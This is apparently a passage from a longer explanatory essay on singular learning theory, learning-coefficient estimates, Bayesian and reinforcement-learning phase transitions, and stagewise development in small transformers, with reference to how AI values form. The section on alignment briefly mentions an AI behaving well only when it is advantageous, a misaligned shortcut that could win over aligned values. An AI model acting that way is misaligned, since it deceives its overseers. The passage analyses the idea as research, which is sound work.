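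*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers and pointed out that the usual convergence proofs rely on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks. The plain sampler sometimes returned plausible but wrong values without warning. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. This is a problem for anyone tracking a training run, because degeneracy is what is supposed to change between checkpoints. A version that adapts its step size to each weight did better, and its failures were obvious when its settings were wrong.

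In practice, researchers look for a range of settings over which the estimate stays stable. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes trying many step sizes and choosing from a range where the estimate was flat. Murfet said he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value. That seems right, although a sampler whose bias varies with degeneracy can distort changes too.

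### How steady data produces a sudden switch

After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the setting's average loss on those examples. A solution is a region of weight settings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The region's free energy $F$ is the negative logarithm of this sum, so a lower free energy means a more probable solution.

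The LLC enters because only some of the settings in a region count. If a setting's loss is much more than $1/n$ above the region's minimum, the exponential makes its share negligible. The settings that remain fill a volume of roughly $(1/n)^\lambda$, by the definition of the LLC. The region's total is therefore about $e^{-nL} n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is now the loss at the minimum, and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

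$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The first term is a penalty for errors and the second a penalty for complexity. The error penalty grows in proportion to the data, while the complexity penalty grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore be ahead at first and fall behind later. The switch comes at the sample size $n^*$ where the two free energies are equal:

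$$n^* L_{\text{simple}} + \lambda_{\text{simple}} \log n^* = n^* L_{\text{complex}} + \lambda_{\text{complex}} \log n^*,$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}}}{L_{\text{simple}} - L_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the LLCs differ by 100 and the losses by 0.05. The right-hand side is 2,000, and $n^*$ is about 19,800.

| Examples | Extra error penalty of the simple solution | Extra complexity penalty of the complex solution | Odds |
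|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 852 | $e^{602}$ to 1 for simple |
| 18,000 | 900 | 980 | $e^{80}$ to 1 for simple |
| 19,800 | 990 | 989 | close to even |
| 22,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | $e^{100}$ to 1 for complex |

The switch around example 19,800 happens without any special change in the data. Each example shifts the odds by only about 4.5%, but the shifts compound, so within about 200 examples the odds go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. With a series of possible solutions, the learner can switch several times, each time to a more complex and more accurate solution, with long stable periods in between.

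Even the idealised theory predicts abrupt stages only when the competing solutions differ enough in LLC and loss. If the LLCs differ by only 1 and the losses by 0.0005, the ratio is still 2,000 and $n^*$ is still about 19,800. But the odds shift only from about 2 to 1 for the simple solution at 18,000 examples to less than 3 to 1 against it at 22,000, which most people would call gradual.

The formula also describes only the limit of large $n$ and leaves out smaller terms that can matter when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues checked it on their toy network by sampling from the posterior directly. After they added a constant term for the starting probabilities, the formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples, and they observed the switch between 600 and 700. Without the constant, the formula would have predicted about 445.

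### A simple solution with the wrong values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Suppose the training data specifies the developers' intentions perfectly, so the aligned solution has the lowest loss. That solution is probably complex, because human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that gives the right answer in most training cases could be much simpler. A Bayesian learner would then prefer the shortcut until it had seen enough data, even though the data had no flaws.

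We can use the numbers above to estimate how much data might be enough. If the shortcut fails on one example in 100 and each failure adds 5 to the loss, the average difference in loss is 0.05. If the LLCs differ by 100, the learner then switches at about 19,800 examples. If the shortcut fails on only one example in 10,000, the learner switches at about 3 million. Failures that are 100 times rarer therefore take about 150 times as much data to correct, which is a problem if the moral exceptions that matter most are also rare. If the two solutions never differ on the training data, like seeking cheese and seeking the corner when the cheese is always in the corner, no amount of data will cause a switch, and more data only increases the simpler solution's lead.

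The premise that aligned solutions are more complex is the argument's weak point. *You Are What You Eat* is a position paper that defends this premise as plausible without estimating the LLC of any aligned or misaligned solution. The LLC depends on the network and the data, and a language model has learned a great deal about honesty and kindness from human writing before anyone tries to align it. Acting on those concepts might take little extra complexity, perhaps less than a strategy of behaving well only when it is advantageous. The argument does establish that perfect data isn't sufficient to align a Bayesian learner, but not which values that learner would end up with.

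### From the posterior to gradient descent

A real training run, unlike the Bayesian learner, has a single setting of the weights at a time and often goes through the same data many times. Chen and colleagues conjecture that whenever training moves rapidly from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Nobody has proved it. Murfet said that treating further training like further samples is "not a theoretically justified step", only a guess to check by experiment.

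The hypothesis allows for switches in the posterior that don't happen in training. Two solutions may be far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss, which can stop gradient descent but doesn't affect the posterior. Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon in training. They saw other transitions, including several between variants of a square and one from a square to a pentagon. Each lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC, and for all but two, the free energy formula suggested a matching switch in the posterior. The two exceptions were inconclusive, because any switch would come at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable. This is decent support for the hypothesis, but the network was tiny, and in some experiments they started training near a square to make transitions easier to see.

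Evidence from other networks is mixed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure* as first approaching a general solution with a lower LLC, then settling on a memorised one with a higher LLC, much as a posterior might with growing data. But the LLC moves the other way in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples early and gets new examples right only much later. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) from 100 random seeds. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples rose sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed.

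Grokking is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If the general solution is simpler than the memorised one and fits the data at least as well, the formula already ranks it higher, unless the smaller terms are large enough to matter. The long delay and sudden change must then come from gradient descent. Cullen and colleagues accordingly use the theory to explain which solution has the higher posterior probability, and the dynamics of training to explain when the network reaches it. They also avoid equating sample size with training time.

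Free energy doesn't seem to predict the timing very well either. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) proposed that the size of the change in free energy determines how long a network takes to make a transition. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and in those the relationship was in the predicted direction but weak. In 60 toy networks like the one Chen and colleagues used, even the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions.

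Stages in a real training run aren't necessarily evidence for the Bayesian account, because the dynamics of gradient descent can also produce them. Deep linear networks tend to learn in steps, with plateaus near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Theorists studied this behaviour without using singular learning theory. Murfet thinks that the two accounts describe the same thing in this case, since each step also raises the LLC. But the hypothesis leaves unproved whether they do so in ordinary networks.

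### What the theory doesn't claim

Singular learning theory allows for gradual change as well as transitions. Between transitions, the posterior keeps narrowing around the current solution, and predictions can keep improving smoothly. Transitions also don't have to show up in the overall loss. Murfet guesses that a large model learns many things at once, so one part may be going through a transition while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, and the total loss falls smoothly throughout. If transitions can be this local, a smooth loss curve is no evidence against them, and researchers have to measure parts of the network separately. Murfet also said in 2024 that it was unclear whether the theory's phases matter for very large models at all.

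The original theory is also about predicting data and doesn't specifically cover values or reward, although Elliott and colleagues have since proved a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss.

The theory doesn't imply that an old value disappears when a new one takes over. A "solution" is a region of weights for the whole network, and a complex solution may well contain the simple one as a component, as in a mouse that heads for the corner unless it can see cheese. Singular learning theory conflicts more clearly with shard theory over whether the order of experience matters. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian learner whose examples are independent, because the posterior depends only on which examples it has seen. This isn't guaranteed for gradient descent, so a real network could fit shard theory on this point even if its values arrived in sudden stages.

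## Can gradual reinforcement alone produce a sudden change in behaviour?

Reinforcement can change behaviour suddenly even when the same rule governs every update and no new structure forms inside the network. Suppose a mouse keeps coming to a fork. One path leads to cheese, worth a reward of 1, and the other leads nowhere. A single weight, $\theta$, controls the choice, and the mouse takes the cheese path with probability

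$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

Under REINFORCE, the average update to $\theta$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The factor $p$ is there because the mouse gets a reward, and so learns something, only when it happens to take the right path. The factor $1-p$ is there because a choice that is already nearly certain has little room to become more so. The change in $\theta$ then changes $p$, which brings in $p(1-p)$ a second time, because that is the slope of the curve above. Multiplying the two gives

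$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $k$ depends on the learning rate. In units of $1/k$, $p$ takes about 905 to go from 0.001 to 0.01, another 95 to reach 0.1, and only 27 more to reach 0.9. On a plot, the mouse seems to learn nothing for 97% of the time and then switches to the cheese. But the rule never changed, and the only thing that moved inside the mouse was one weight, always in the same direction.

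The plateau is longer when the mouse starts with a smaller $p$. While $p$ is small, the rule is close to $dp/dt = kp^2$, and the wait is about $1/p$. A mouse that starts at 0.0001 needs about 9,000 units of time to reach 0.001, but its final climb still takes 27. Long plateaus can also occur when there are many options to choose from. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that on some problems gradient ascent stays stuck in a poor region for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions. Real training is also noisier than the formula, which describes the average update. At $p = 0.001$, about nine out of ten batches of 100 attempts contain no success, so the mouse learns nothing from them.

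The stage account predicts much the same curve. Elliott and colleagues predict that regret should plateau, drop suddenly, and plateau again during training. Regret at the fork also follows this pattern, since it equals $1-p$ and so stays near 1 before dropping. Elliott and colleagues also predict that changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition, but a lower starting probability delays the jump at the fork too.

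### Abruptness depends on the update rule

Other update rules produce very different curves for the same mouse. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several algorithms for training language models on right-or-wrong answers all do gradient ascent on increasing functions of the probability of a right answer, but the function differs between algorithms. For REINFORCE, it is the probability itself. For rejection sampling, which discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the right ones, it is approximately the logarithm of the probability. For GRPO, a popular method that divides rewards by their standard deviation, it is approximately the arcsine of the square root of the probability. For a single weight, these functions produce the first three curves below.

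The fourth comes from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities rather than the change in weights. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that reinforcement then follows the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how a successful strategy spreads through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had made the same connection.

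| Method | $dp/dt$ | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $k\,p^2(1-p)^2$ | 905 | 95 | 27 |
| GRPO (idealised) | $k\,[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$ | 43 | 14 | 11 |
| Rejection sampling (idealised) | $k\,p(1-p)^2$ | 2.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| Natural gradient | $k\,p(1-p)$ | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The size of $k$ can differ between methods, so only the proportions within a row matter. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes less than 3% of the time with REINFORCE, but nearly half with the natural gradient, where most people would call the change gradual. The task, the reward and the final behaviour are the same in every row.

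The GRPO row assumes that the model samples many answers to each question. If it samples only eight and its success rate is 0.001, a group will very rarely contain more than one success. By Davis and Recht's formula, the early curve then has the same shape as REINFORCE's and is only about 2.6 times faster. We should therefore expect a long plateau and then a jump when developers use reinforcement to bring out a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows.

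### Learning one thing at a time

A network with several things to learn can go through a whole series of jumps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out why this happens in deep linear networks. In the smallest case, the output is the input multiplied by two weights, $a$ and $b$. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the other way round, so if both start near zero, neither can grow much until the other has. When they start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows

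$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the relationship between input and output in the data, and $\tau$ is larger when the learning rate is smaller.

Real data contains many such relationships, called modes, and in the simplest case each follows this equation separately. Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at one millionth. In units of $\tau$, the stronger mode rises from 10% to 90% of its final value between times 3.1 and 4.2, and the weaker one between 5.8 and 8.0. The loss falls, levels off near a saddle point, and falls again, although the data and the update rule stay the same. These steps appear because the modes rise at different times. No single rise is especially abrupt, since each mode follows the same kind of equation as the natural-gradient row of the table.

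Many other networks also move from saddle to saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) starts from the fact that a large network can reproduce a small one exactly, for example by leaving some of its units idle. The small network's best solution is then a point where the large network's gradient is zero, usually a saddle. Training can approach one of these points, slow down, and then move on to the next, using one or a few more units each time. Depending on the architecture, a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. In simple attention networks, this happens because a head grows faster the larger it is, so the head that happens to start largest pulls far ahead of the rest, much as in the race at the fork.

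Training does not have to go in steps. Zhang and colleagues removed all but the first plateau in a linear network by giving every mode the same strength. They shortened the plateaus in attention networks by adding heads, and in both kinds of network by starting from larger random weights. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, though many deeper ones behaved similarly in simulations. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an idealised version of the optimiser Muon learns all the modes of a deep linear network at once and never passes near the saddles. So whether training goes in steps can depend on an engineering choice unrelated to the task.

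Animals also seem to go through distinct strategies as they learn, which might suggest they are testing hypotheses. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, point out that gradient descent produces similar sequences in networks that don't explicitly represent strategies.

Reinforcement learning has a further source of plateaus, because the agent learns only from what it already does. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a problem that amounts to a mouse with two rooms, where the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Besides a weight for each room, the mouse has one shared weight that favours left everywhere. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be its chances of success in the two rooms, and write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for the same expression in the second room. Then

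$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2,$$

and the equation for $J_2$ is the same with the rooms swapped. The first term is the curve from the fork, with $k = 2$. The second comes from the shared weight, which can't help in one room without doing harm in the other.

Suppose the mouse succeeds 30% of the time in the first room and 5% in the second. Then its success rate in the first room, $J_1$, rises at a rate of 0.078, while its success rate in the second, $J_2$, falls at a rate of 0.005. The mouse gets worse in the second room while it learns the first, so it has further to go by the time it can make progress there. About a fifth of the runs that began with poor performance passed through an extremely flat plateau. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave each room its own network, which removed the conflict, or had the mouse explore at random, so that it no longer learned only from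 its own habits.

Schaul and colleagues also tried eight contexts at once. Typically, the network learned roughly three of them before it reached a plateau, then learned the others one by one, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. If we think of each context's habit as a small shard, shard theory's own mechanism produced this stepwise learning. They add that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because many common engineering tricks happen to prevent them.

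### When only complete success counts

Long tasks can make the jumps sharper. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that must carry out $L$ steps in a row and gets a reward only if the final answer is right. Apart from lucky guesses, its success rate is about $\Delta^L$, where $\Delta$ measures its reliability at each step. Raising $\Delta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts success on five-step problems from 59% to 95%, but on 45-step problems from under 1% to 64%.

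The earlier example of a mouse that needs ten correct moves to reach the cheese shows this effect. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues used the same argument against claims of "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly as developers built larger language models. Many of the jumps became smooth when they switched to measures that gave partial credit. Their argument was about model size, but it applies equally well to training time. One reply is that we sometimes care about the all-or-nothing measure, since an assistant that reveals a secret to even one person in ten has failed to keep it.

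In reinforcement learning, the network also learns from the all-or-nothing score, so plotting a different measure won't necessarily remove the plateau. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the gradient is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, so when success is rare, the gradient is tiny and $\Delta$ hardly changes. Their experiments with long problems are consistent with this. Rewards stayed flat, and the network's attention to the right step, a partial-credit measure, also stopped improving.

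Adding easier problems can smooth out the learning curve without changing the update rule. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were close together, such as 4, 6 and 10 digits, each began to improve soon after the one before it. When the gaps were wide, as with 4, 10 and 18 digits, the 10-digit problems stayed on a long plateau and the 18-digit problems remained at zero for all 1,000 updates. According to their theory, the easy problems keep improving the model's internal mechanism during such a plateau, long after their own rewards have levelled off. Multiplication is an ability rather than a value, but the same reasoning should apply to any goal that is rewarded only after many correct steps.

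### Steps inside a smooth curve

Many sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve, as Murfet suspects they do in large models. Suppose a language model learns 1,000 separate things, each within 1% of the training run, at evenly spaced times. At any moment it is learning about ten of them, so its average performance improves in a nearly straight line.

Language model pretraining seems to work somewhat like this. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 110 pretraining runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens in context, such as a particular word in a particular passage. Typically, a token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short period and levelled off again. Many of these drops came early and progressively fewer came later, and together they added up to the familiar smooth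 loss curve. The timing for a given token was similar across random seeds, so the drops aren't just noise.

Wang and colleagues then used the timing to give more weight to training texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. This is good evidence that the learning times are meaningful, but weaker evidence that every token has a sharp transition. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token, and such a curve can also fit a fairly gradual decline.

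Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden transitions in groups of examples. Their method splits each change in the loss according to the direction in which the weights moved, then groups the examples whose losses change together. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, some of these groups corresponded to recognisable skills that the model learned suddenly, although this was not visible in the overall loss.

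Average scores for values, such as the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured, could also hide sudden changes. If a model's stance on each question shifted abruptly, but at different times for different questions, its average stance would change gradually.

Hidden steps are also a problem for developmental interpretability. If small transitions happen constantly throughout the network, the network as a whole may not have any stages, and almost any smooth curve can be redescribed as a sum of S-shaped ones. To claim that a value formed in a stage, researchers need a way to pick out the relevant part of the network or its behaviour without first searching for something that jumps. Even then, an S-shaped curve for that part would be weak evidence of a stage, since reinforcement and ordinary gradient descent both produce S-shaped curves.

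### Evidence that doesn't depend on the curve

Internal structure is more informative than the curve. At the fork, the same weight produces both the plateau and the jump. If a new mechanism formed at the jump, or an old one disappeared, the network would have gone through a stage in a stronger sense. This wouldn't show that a Bayesian switch caused it, because saddle-to-saddle learning also brings new units into use at each transition. Researchers who looked for new structure only at the jump could also miss a mechanism that had been developing throughout the plateau, as in Huang and colleagues' theory.

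Another clue is whether the order in which solutions appear depends on their complexity. In the free energy formula, the order depends on complexity and loss. At the fork, it depends on how often the agent tries a behaviour and gets a reward. These explanations are hard to separate because an agent is more likely to try simple behaviour by chance. The effects of frequency can look like those of complexity in supervised learning too. *Position* (2025) describes a simple model that learns its most frequent skills first, each along an S-shaped curve. A better test would compare a simple behaviour that the agent rarely tries with a complex one that it tries often.

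Even if the simple behaviour came first, the Bayesian account wouldn't be the only explanation. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that training time grows steeply with a target's "leap", which is roughly the number of new inputs a network must learn at once because no easier step leads to them. With 100 inputs, going from a leap of 2 to a leap of 3 would make learning about 100 times slower. To support singular learning theory in particular, the LLC would have to predict the timing better than measures like leap.

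Shard theorists also expect the order of experience to matter, whereas it doesn't for a Bayesian learner with independent examples. In the two-room problem, a mouse that starts out slightly better in one room will usually master that room first. But it should eventually master both, so its starting point affects only the order in which it masters them. A lasting difference would be much stronger evidence for shard theory, for example if agents that had the same experiences in a different order ended training with different values.

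Finally, a change in many contexts at once is harder to explain by separate reinforcement in each context. Suppose a mouse faces two forks, with a separate weight for each, and its chance of choosing the cheese starts at 0.001 at the first and 0.002 at the second. Under REINFORCE, that chance reaches 90% after about 1,026 units of time at the first fork and about 525 at the second. Each climb from 10% to 90% takes only 27 units, so the two jumps happen far apart. If behaviour instead shifted at the same moment in dozens of contexts, including some where the agent had never received a reward, those contexts would almost certainly share some mechanism. That mechanism could still have developed gradually, with one shared weight growing until it crossed a threshold that changed behaviour in all of them.

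## What have measurements of developmental stages in transformers found?

Most of the evidence on how internal structure develops comes from small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In the main study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two small transformers and used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide each training run into stages. The article is the journal version of their 2024 paper, whose unusual definition of a stage was discussed earlier.

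Both networks had tasks that reward in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of an input to do better on later parts, without any change to the weights. For example, a model that has never seen the name "Dursley" will predict it badly the first time it appears in a story. The second time, a model capable of in-context learning can complete the name from its first few letters.

One network was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text for 50,000 updates. The researchers measured its in-context learning by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The other network had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression. Each input listed pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed a linear rule, plus some noise, and the network had to predict $y$ for the next $x$. The rule changed with each input, so the network could only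 do well by working it out from the pairs.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and calculated its slope on a logarithmic time axis. They placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and structure between the boundaries. For the language model, they found the following.

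| Updates | Main development | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Pairs of neighbouring tokens | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No major change | −0.34 | +1.77 |

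By about update 900, the model's predictions were close to those you would get by counting how often each token follows another in the training text. They did not yet depend on word order beyond adjacent tokens. Setting the weights that encode each token's position to zero made almost no difference until the second stage, when the model began to learn longer sequences, such as the tokens that make up "Supreme" and "database".

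An induction circuit, a mechanism Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022, formed during the third and fourth stages. It consists of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A previous-token head labels each token with the token before it. An induction head uses these labels to find the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and predicts that it will come next again. If "urs" followed "D" earlier in the story, the model predicts "urs" after the next "D".

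The sequence was reproducible. The language model went through the first four stages with all five random seeds, although the last stage split into two or more parts with three of them. The regression network went through the same five stages with every seed. More conventional measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the regression network's four boundaries, so the LLC seems to detect something that they miss.

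But the model was changing for most of the time between the stage boundaries, which were brief pauses, so these results don't show long stable periods followed by jumps. Almost half of the LLC's net rise came in the first 2% of the run. Only the last stage, which took up two-thirds of the run, resembles a long stable period. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together near the start of the second stage, thousands of updates before the model's outputs showed in-context learning.

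The division into stages also depends on how researchers space the checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, which time axis they use, and how flat they require the curve to be to count as a pause. Hoogland and colleagues also searched for developments that matched each stage instead of predicting them. This makes a match weaker evidence, because a search with many measures will probably turn up some matches by chance.

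They describe their results as "suggestive evidence" of a link between the geometry of the loss and the network's development, and leave causation to future work. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses in between.

### When the LLC falls or misses a change

The method grew out of the toy network that Chen and colleagues studied, where the loss fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They started 400 training runs from weights sampled from the posterior, and the loss plateaued at values that matched solutions they had already derived mathematically. Nobody has a similar list of solutions for a language model, so we can't check whether a plateau in its LLC corresponds to a solution. Strictly speaking, the LLC isn't defined at most checkpoints, because they aren't at a minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues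 still got stable estimates at such checkpoints, but they consider the reason the method works there an open problem.

The regression network didn't follow the staircase pattern. In its first 1,000 updates it learned to predict roughly zero for everything, which is the best guess without looking at the pairs, and the LLC rose by 21. By update 40,000 it could infer the rule from the pairs, and the LLC had risen by another 149. Between updates 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell by 56, a third of what it had gained, while the loss kept falling slightly, by 0.12.

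Many weights in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations, went to zero during this time. Many other weights then stopped affecting the output, which could explain part of the fall in the LLC. The network also became worse at handling unusually large values of $x$, even as it improved on typical ones. Tests on typical data alone would have shown a small improvement but not this decline.

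The Bayesian account has trouble explaining this, as it does with grokking, because the later solution was both simpler and more accurate. The usual theory of saddle-to-saddle learning doesn't explain it either, because that theory predicts that complexity will rise. Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing.

The LLC can fall or hold steady while new structure forms. In one informal experiment, a small transformer with two attention heads learned to sort lists of numbers almost perfectly after a few hundred updates. Around update 1,000, the LLC began to fall as the heads divided the numbers between them, each handling certain ranges. The new arrangement was both more organised and simpler. When the experimenters added noise to the training data, the heads settled into opposite roles without any drop in the LLC.

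A student project on arithmetic produced a clearer negative result. A one-layer transformer was trained on addition and multiplication modulo 113 together, with addition making up between 30% and 70% of the 16,900 training problems. When the mix was uneven, the network generalised sooner on the more common operation. The LLC rose as the network memorised the problems and then declined once, whatever the mix, although the student had expected a separate stage for each operation. Spikes in the loss made the measurements noisy, which may have hidden a second step. Still, if a network can learn two operations at different times without two visible stages in its LLC, the same could happen with two values.

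### Measuring one component at a time

A possible remedy is to measure parts of the network separately, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did for the same kind of two-layer language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. To measure the complexity of one attention head, they varied only that head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on a particular type of data, such as computer code, to see how much the head mattered for that type. They trust the ranking of these estimates more than their exact values.

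The curves for different heads looked much alike at the start of training, then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' roles. For example, previous-token heads fell in one group and induction heads in another. In the second layer, heads that memorised many token sequences had higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule such as induction.

Wang and colleagues also used the refined measure to make a successful prediction. The model had two induction heads with nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, so they expected that head to specialise in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This is stronger evidence than a match found by searching, because they used the LLC to decide where to look and then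 confirmed the prediction with a different kind of test.

They also found that some attention heads changed function during training. Early on, heads in both layers separately memorised simple token sequences. Later, some first-layer heads did less of this and began passing information to second-layer heads, which used it for harder patterns such as nested brackets. The second layer also took over some of the simple sequences from the first. Shard theory predicts that early heuristics survive inside later ones. In a sense these did, since the model could still predict the sequences, but the heads that originally memorised them had taken on other functions.

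### When a training example matters most

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that if training goes through transitions, the effect of a training example should depend on when the network sees it. The influence of one example on another is how much the loss on the second would change if the first counted slightly more in training. The researchers estimate it by sampling network weights near a checkpoint and checking whether the losses on the two examples rise and fall together.

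Suppose a Bayesian learner is partway through a switch, with probability $p$ on the old solution and $1-p$ on the new one. The switch then adds a term of size

$$p(1-p)\,d_i\,d_j$$

to the influence between examples $i$ and $j$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$, and $d_j$ is the same for example $j$. At $p = 0.5$ this term is about 25 times as large as at $p = 0.99$. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most of all for examples on which the solutions disagree strongly. It can also change sign, so that an example that used to help now does harm.

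Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of living things. Such a network learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow, because both are animals. Later it made the sparrow harder to learn, and this harmful influence peaked as the network began to separate mammals from birds. The losses changed in a similar way when the researchers retrained the network without the dog. When they removed examples only briefly, the effect was largest at the estimated peak.

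The prediction was right, but this test can't show whether a Bayesian switch was responsible. Linear networks of this kind learn in steps for reasons Saxe and colleagues worked out, and Lee and colleagues derived similar influence curves directly from those learning dynamics. They acknowledge that the link between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent is the main theoretical gap in their work.

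The results from language models are more mixed. Lee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to strengthen around update 128, kept strengthening for about 30,000 updates, and then weakened. The timing agrees with earlier work on induction circuits in these models. But the rise took about a fifth of the training run, so it is hard to call it a sudden transition.

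In a small language model that the researchers trained themselves, the rise was sharp. They also gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times in training. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the circuit was starting to form than it did earlier. Timing therefore affects how quickly gradient descent learns something, but this experiment doesn't show that it affects what the network finally learns.

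### Larger models

In larger models, researchers have mostly tested whether the LLC can be measured at all. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated it across training for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress, as expected if the LLC measures complexity. For quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, the relationship was linear over much of training. These results are reassuring because the estimates can't be checked against the true LLC of a large transformer, which nobody knows, but they don't show that training went through stages.

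Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion weights to track how it learned to choose the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. By disabling and altering parts of the network, they identified 26 components that contribute to this skill. The model learned the skill gradually and never mastered it, with a final accuracy of 59.5%.

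Ji and colleagues found a problem with the usual way of estimating the LLC. The sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the loss near the trained weights. The much smaller networks in the main study may not have this problem. Ji and colleagues avoided it by staying close to the trained weights and counting the directions in which the loss rises steeply, which is roughly what the LLC measures there.

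Ji and colleagues then compared changes in this count with changes in how much disabling a component worsened the predictions. The typical correlation was 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 for the 26 components in it. They explain that the circuit's components became more important by growing stronger in directions that already mattered, which doesn't add to the count.

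This is a serious problem for using the LLC to compare the two theories. A mechanism that grows stronger without becoming more complex is very close to what shard theorists mean by reinforcement. The LLC could stay flat while this happens, so a flat curve can't rule out gradual growth in a value. However, the finding from Ji and colleagues comes from one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between a component's estimated LLC and its importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

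In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a related method on a reward model, which judges answers, to reduce its bias towards long and heavily formatted ones. The model had 9 billion weights. They measured it after it had been trained, so the results don't show whether the bias had formed in a discrete stage.

### From mechanisms to values

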